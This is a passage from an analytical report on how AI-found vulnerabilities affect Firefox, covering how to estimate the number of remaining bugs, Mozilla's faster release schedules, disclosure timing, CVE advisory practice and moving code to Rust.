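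Mozilla could clear up much of this by publishing, for each security bug it fixes, the version that introduced it. This would also help test one of Holley's worries, that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand. Geer raised a similar point in 2014, when colleagues told him about web applications so large that only machines could have written them. He thought this might change his view that vulnerabilities were scarce, but couldn't say in which direction.

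### What would support Holley's forecast

The best evidence that Firefox is running out of bugs would be a stronger model finding very little in code that weaker models have already searched. The closest test so far is GPT-6 Cyber, which found plenty, but nobody has published how much of the code was new or how much computing the search used. A fairer test would use one fixed release of Firefox, repair every bug that the older models found in it, and give the next model the same files and computing budget. If two or three such rounds found fewer and fewer bugs even as the models improved, that would be hard to explain except by a shortage of bugs.

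A second test would measure how much the findings of independent searchers overlap. Suppose that two companies search the same release with different models and each finds 80 bugs. If 60 of the bugs are the same, the first company has found three quarters of what the second found, and a reasonable estimate of the total is 80 × 80 / 60, or about 107. If only 8 are the same, the estimate is 800. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both models find the easy bugs and miss the same hard ones, which is likely for models with similar training. A small overlap would therefore be strong evidence against Holley's view, stronger than a large overlap would be for it.

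The companies would have to do this before Mozilla fixed anything, since a fixed bug can't be found again. They would also have to report their duplicates, which Mozilla's advisories don't show.

Exploit prices might eventually provide some evidence from the attackers' side. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes RAND's judgement that a serious attacker could always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and that most of the price reflected the exploit's value and scarcity rather than the labour of making it. If Firefox is running out of usable flaws, working exploits for it should become much more expensive, even though AI is making them cheaper to build.

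## How release schedules and disclosure practice have changed

As long as Mozilla keeps finding bugs in Firefox, its users' safety depends on how it publishes the fixes. During 2026 Mozilla began releasing updates more often and changed how it lists bugs in its advisories. In October it announced a plan to publish fixes in a different order, so that they help attackers less.

### From private report to public bug

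Browser makers mostly practise coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed period. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, a guide for its developers, describes roughly this order of events:

1. Someone reports a bug, and Mozilla hides everything about it except its number.
2. A developer writes a fix and adds it to Firefox's public source code without mentioning security.
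3. Mozilla ships a release with the fix and publishes an advisory.
4. At least four weeks later, developers publish any test they held back because it would have revealed too much.
5. After about six months and a couple of releases, Mozilla opens the original report to everyone.

AI strains most of this process. Many maintainers receive more reports than they can handle, and somebody else may find the same flaw while they work on a fix. Between steps 2 and 3, the fix is public but users can't install it yet. The median wait was 19 days in the June patch study. Keeping the details secret for months after a release also protects people less if an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix.

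Before AI models could read patches, browser makers already worried that attackers would learn about vulnerabilities from them. Google's *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, a note for Chrome developers, warned that "bad actors and exploit brokers" can watch its source code for fixes. Mozilla tells its developers to leave words such as "exploitable" and "use-after-free", and the name of the person who gave security approval, out of the notes that accompany a change. It tells developers who have to use its public test servers to mix the fix with other work, or "pretend it is related to something else", such as a performance improvement.

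That probably helps against a person who skims thousands of changes for telltale words, but it helps much less against a model that reads the code itself. KIberblick reported that GLM 5.3 still picked out the security fixes in Epoch's October experiment.

Mozilla used to withhold every test that came with a security fix. The guide now tells developers that AI tools have often made this "not worth the extra effort", and that they should hold back a test only if the flaw is unusually hard to work out or trigger. According to SecurityLab, Mozilla had decided by late October to go back to keeping tests secret until release.

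The June study gives some idea of how much hiding tests helps, because Xiao and colleagues removed the tests before showing the patches to the models. Mythos Preview still produced a working crash for 14 of the 18 patches and Opus 4.8 for 11, so the missing tests stopped Mythos Preview at most four times and Opus 4.8 at most seven. Hiding tests takes little effort and is worth doing, but it will probably help less as models improve.

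### Faster Firefox releases

Until May, Mozilla shipped a main version of Firefox every four weeks, with one scheduled small update in between. Meehan (2026) announced in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that Mozilla could now ship a small update in each of the other three weeks. Mozilla was already shipping more than one per cycle on average, but at unpredictable times, and some finished fixes still waited weeks.

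Mozilla then began releasing main versions more often. *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) set a two-week cycle starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September. Firefox 152 had needed up to six small updates, and Mozilla expected to need fewer on the new schedule. Mozilla's list of advisories shows that, under the new schedule, it released security fixes for desktop Firefox every Tuesday from 13 October to 24 November, alternating between main versions and small updates.

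Neither announcement mentions AI. Both discuss predictability and getting fixes and finished features to users sooner. Google had also announced the same change for Chrome on 3 March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) explains that Chrome had shipped weekly security updates since 2023, partly to narrow the patch gap. The new Chrome cycle began on 8 September, according to *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026).

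So Firefox was partly catching up with Chrome, but hundreds of extra fixes must also have made a monthly schedule harder to justify. By October, Mozilla was presenting the faster releases as part of its response to attackers who study patches.

How much do they help? If developers finish fixes at a steady rate, the average wait is half the time between releases plus the time needed for testing. Bobby Holley says a browser needs several days of testing. With four days as an example:

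| Time between releases | Average wait for a fix |
|---|---|
| 28 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 11 days |
| 7 days | 7.5 days |
| 1 day | 4.5 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts the wait by more than half. But Ament and colleagues built their Firefox exploits in under two days and warned that weekly updates might not be fast enough. In this example, even daily releases would be too slow, because testing alone takes longer than building the exploits did.

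Users of the long-term support version of Firefox, which many organisations prefer because it changes less, get main releases more slowly. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reassured them that it receives regular security updates, so there is "no trade-off between staying stable and staying safe". That may be slightly too generous. Mozilla fixed vulnerabilities in the regular version on 3 and 17 November, but published no advisories for the long-term version on those days. If any of those flaws also existed in the long-term version, its users had to wait another week while the fix was public. (The flaws may have been only in newer code.)

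### What faster updates cost

Silvanovich explains that in an emergency a company can usually find the cause and write a fix quickly, and that most of the remaining time goes on testing and delivery. Testing takes time because a bad update can be hard to undo. If an update breaks a phone app, users can install the next version, but if it stops the phone from starting, the phone has to go back to the manufacturer or the shop. Companies therefore often send an update to a few users first and watch for problems, which leaves everyone else exposed for longer.

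A faulty update also makes people less willing to install the next one. Mozilla's *Fixing security holes without introducing new bugs* warned in 2010 that a buggy security update can "erode user trust for future updates".

An incomplete fix may be worse, because it shows attackers where to look while leaving even updated users exposed. In *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, Markovic (2026) reports that a growing share of security fixes later turn out to be incomplete or possible to bypass. Rushed work could explain the increase, or better tools for finding holes in fixes could.

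Mozilla has tried to avoid rushing. Meehan said that the quality standards for adding a fix to a small update would stay the same, and that Mozilla could skip an update when it made sense to. Mason and Ravichandran argue that smaller releases cause less disruption and make problems easier to trace. That is plausible, since a release with fewer changes has fewer possible causes when something breaks. But smaller releases don't give testers more time to notice a problem before users do.

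Faster releases put more strain on the volunteers who answer Firefox users' questions and translate its help pages. Mozilla says support questions rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a typical release, often because a button has moved, data has disappeared or the browser crashes. Moving from a four-week to a two-week cycle cuts the quieter period that follows from 18 days to four. Each increase may be smaller, since Mozilla isn't shipping twice as many features, but it acknowledged that burnout is "a real risk". OMG! Ubuntu reports that Mozilla regards the two-week cycle as an experiment and may change it.

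Silvanovich describes another way to react quickly: building in remote switches beforehand. Apple used one in 2019 to turn off group calls in FaceTime after people discovered that callers could eavesdrop. Testers can try a program with each switch on and off in advance, so the company doesn't have to ship untested code in an emergency. The message that flips the switch is also tiny. Meta has gone further by putting two versions of a video-calling library into one program, so it can switch back if the newer one has problems.

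This works only for things that users can do without for a few days or that have a substitute. Mozilla could perhaps switch off XSLT, the old document-conversion code, but not the code that lays out tables.

### Keeping fixes private until release

Testing limits how fast Mozilla can ship fixes, but Mozilla could reveal less to outsiders while it tests them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to deploy. For Firefox, this would eliminate the part of the patch gap that comes before a release.

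If Mozilla hid security fixes until release, fewer people would see the code before it ships. Firefox is open source, so outsiders can normally review a change, and people who run its test versions try it out. Mozilla would lose much of that help on the changes where mistakes matter most. Projects that build on Firefox's code, such as Tor Browser, would either get the fixes late or need private access, and Mozilla would have to decide whom to trust. Developers already leave the full explanation of a security fix in a hidden bug report, so for about six months outsiders may not know why the code changed.

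Hiding the source also stops protecting users once the update ships, as Mythos Preview's Windows exploits showed, so it would do little for people who put off restarting their browser.

Holley described a different plan in October, according to SecurityLab. An attacker needs to chain a flaw inside the sandbox with one that gets out of it, so Mozilla wants to sort fixes by the layer of defence they repair and publish them at different times. The periods when fixes are public but not yet released would then not overlap between layers, and the unreleased fixes would give an attacker only half of a chain. Ament and colleagues similarly recommend against patching several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together.

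Staggering the fixes keeps the code open and should make attacks harder, but Epoch's own experiment suggests it has limits. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, and staggering wouldn't have stopped attackers from using it. It also does little for someone who hasn't updated in a month, because by then Mozilla will have published fixes for both layers.

Some finished fixes would presumably have to wait to be released, which would leave users exposed to anyone who already knows about those flaws. Holley said Mozilla doesn't want the plan to slow its bug fixing and would need to coordinate several development processes. Mozilla had not set a start date.

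### One advisory for each bug

Mozilla has also become more open about bugs after it fixes them. Braun and Kerschbaumer reported in November that it now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error its own staff find, instead of the rollup CVEs that caused much of the confusion over the number 271. The change came in late August or September. Firefox 154, released on 18 August, still had four "bucket" CVEs, according to the security site MalwareTips, while Firefox 157 had separate entries on 29 September.

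Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that Mozilla was anticipating a "potential change to the CVE Numbering Rules" and linked to a discussion on the CVE Program's GitHub page. The programme runs the CVE identifier system and authorises organisations, including many software makers, to assign the identifiers. Presumably the change would forbid rollups or make them harder to justify.

The change to the rules on rollups is not part of the version that took effect on 25 August. That version's list of changes doesn't mention rollups, and Mozilla was still calling the change "potential" on 2 November. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) recommends that organisations give different identifiers to vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently, so Mozilla's rollups went against the programme's advice but didn't break a rule. The programme's board would have to give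 members notice and a chance to comment before approving the change. It can't apply changes to existing identifiers, so Mozilla would not have to split up its April rollups.

Braun and Kerschbaumer also warned that CVE counts "alone are not a reliable measure of security", because companies don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they find themselves. The CVE Program recommends that companies disclose flaws that could cause significant harm or that require action from other people, but it doesn't compel them to. A company that fixes 300 bugs and lists none can therefore look safer than one that fixes the same number and lists them all.

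Mozilla's own advisories can mislead in a similar way. The one for Firefox 157 has nearly twice as many entries as the one for Firefox 150 but covers only about a fifth as many bugs. Even a careful count of bugs doesn't show how safe a browser is. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) covered the 13 October release, and two weeks later Arghire reported 167 fixes in Firefox 159. The browser can't have become twice as dangerous in that time. Mozilla may have searched harder or cleared a backlog, and anyone who installed the update was safer.

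Separate entries let outsiders see the severity of each bug and who reported it. If Mozilla had published them in April, SecurityWeek would not have had to guess how serious the 271 bugs were. But they also create more work for companies that assess every CVE before they update.

### The twelve reports Mozilla opened early

Mozilla answered its critics on 7 May by making twelve bug reports public, 16 days after releasing Firefox 150. It normally waits about six months. Mozilla called the early disclosure a "calculated decision", citing the extraordinary interest in its announcement and the need for other software makers to act quickly.

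The reports let sceptics read how each flaw worked and judge whether it was trivial. Until then they had only a total and an advisory that seemed to contradict it. The programmer Willison picked out the 15-year-old and 20-year-old bugs, and was reassured that Firefox's existing defences had blocked many of the model's attempts. Davi Ottenheimer remained unconvinced but could now compare Mythos Preview's findings with those of cheaper models.

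But the twelve reports are only about 4% of the 271, and Mozilla chose them. It said it had tried to cover a range of browser components and that the selection was "somewhat arbitrary". The reports show that the model could find subtle, serious bugs, but Mozilla would have needed to publish a random sample to show how many of the 271 were like that. If Mozilla keeps to its usual timetable, the other reports will start to become public in late October, which would allow a much better check.

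The risk fell on people who had not updated in those 16 days. Several of the reports describe ways out of the sandbox, and a detailed report saves an attacker some work. The extra danger was probably small, because the fixes were already public and most of the flaws would have been useful only as part of a chain. It was greater for Firefox users facing less skilled attackers, who in May had no open model like GLM 5.3 to reconstruct a flaw for them. Opening a few reports seems reasonable given that other projects could use the evidence, though the people put at risk had no say.

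### Whether 90 days is too long or too short

Mozilla can choose when to publish a bug that its own staff found. When an outsider finds one, the two sides need to agree on timing, and many researchers give the software's maker 90 days before they publish. Google's Project Zero did the most to make 90 days standard. The deadline is meant to stop companies from ignoring reports, which used to be common.

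AI gives people reasons to want a shorter limit. If many people run similar models on the same code, someone else may find the flaw before the 90 days are up. RAND's 2017 study estimated this chance at less than 1%, but it looked at flaws that people had found and kept secret. Even if AI has made rediscovery ten times as likely, the chance would still be under 10% for an average flaw. The average may be a poor guide, though, because several people have probably already found any flaw that a free model finds on its first try, while a flaw that took a restricted model a thousand runs may stay hidden for years.

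Maintainers' workload is a reason for a longer deadline. If a project's only maintainer receives ten serious reports on the same day and fixes them one at a time, at the two-week average Anthropic gives, the sixth fix will be ready on day 84 and the seventh on day 98. The last four fixes will therefore miss a 90-day deadline.

Anthropic's public tally shows that at least 60% of the flaws it had reported by 22 May still had no known fix in November. Even allowing for fixes that Anthropic missed, a strict 90-day limit would probably have put the details of hundreds of unfixed flaws online.

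Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This gives them more time without changing any deadline, because the disclosure period begins only when they receive the report. But an attacker can find the flaw just as easily while the report waits in Anthropic's queue, and the maintainer doesn't know the flaw exists.

Curl makes reports of minor vulnerabilities public, so they need no disclosure deadline. This suits flaws that would barely help an attacker, but it would be reckless for serious ones.

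A single disclosure deadline for every flaw now looks harder to defend. Whoever finds a flaw could run a widely available model on the same code and ask for a faster fix if that model finds it too. Maintainers could have longer to fix flaws that only the strongest models can find. This would require some computing and some trust, and the extra time would shrink as better models became available.

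The CVE Program doesn't require any particular disclosure policy, but one of its August changes helps people who want to publish. An organisation that assigns CVEs must now offer a way to request one without agreeing to terms that would restrict publication of the record. If a flaw is already public and the responsible organisation doesn't respond within 72 hours, the programme can have someone else assign the CVE.

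In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, so that people could update first. The June study suggests that this wait now protects them less, because for many flaws a capable model can work from the fix without those details.

### Preventing bugs instead of patching faster

Xiao and colleagues, whose study did much to show that patches arrive too slowly, propose a "more durable" answer than speeding them up. They recommend moving critical components to languages such as Rust, to reduce the number of bugs, and adding defences that make a whole type of exploit fail. One such defence is a hardware shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses a program returns to after finishing each task. If an attacker changes the ordinary copy, the two no longer match and the processor stops the program.

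Preventing a bug avoids the need for a report, embargo or update, and leaves attackers no patch to study. Mozilla's frozen prototypes show that prevention can work against AI models, at least for one route out of the sandbox.

The twelve published reports give a rough idea of how much Rust would help. At least five describe a use-after-free, which Rust normally rules out before the program runs. Another describes Firefox reading past the end of a block of memory, which Rust also normally prevents. But Rust would not have stopped Firefox from sending an untrusted wallpaper image to its privileged process, because that was a mistake about what to trust. It also would not have prevented the WebAssembly flaw, in which Firefox's compiler removed a necessary step from the code it produced, because a compiler written in Rust can have the same bug.

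Rewriting old code is also slow and can introduce new errors. Checking new code is an easier way to reduce the number of bugs. In May, Mozilla planned to have its AI pipeline scan each change as developers added it to Firefox, and SecurityLab reported in October that Mozilla was checking new code. Bugs caught before release never reach users, but Mozilla still has to find and patch the ones already in Firefox.
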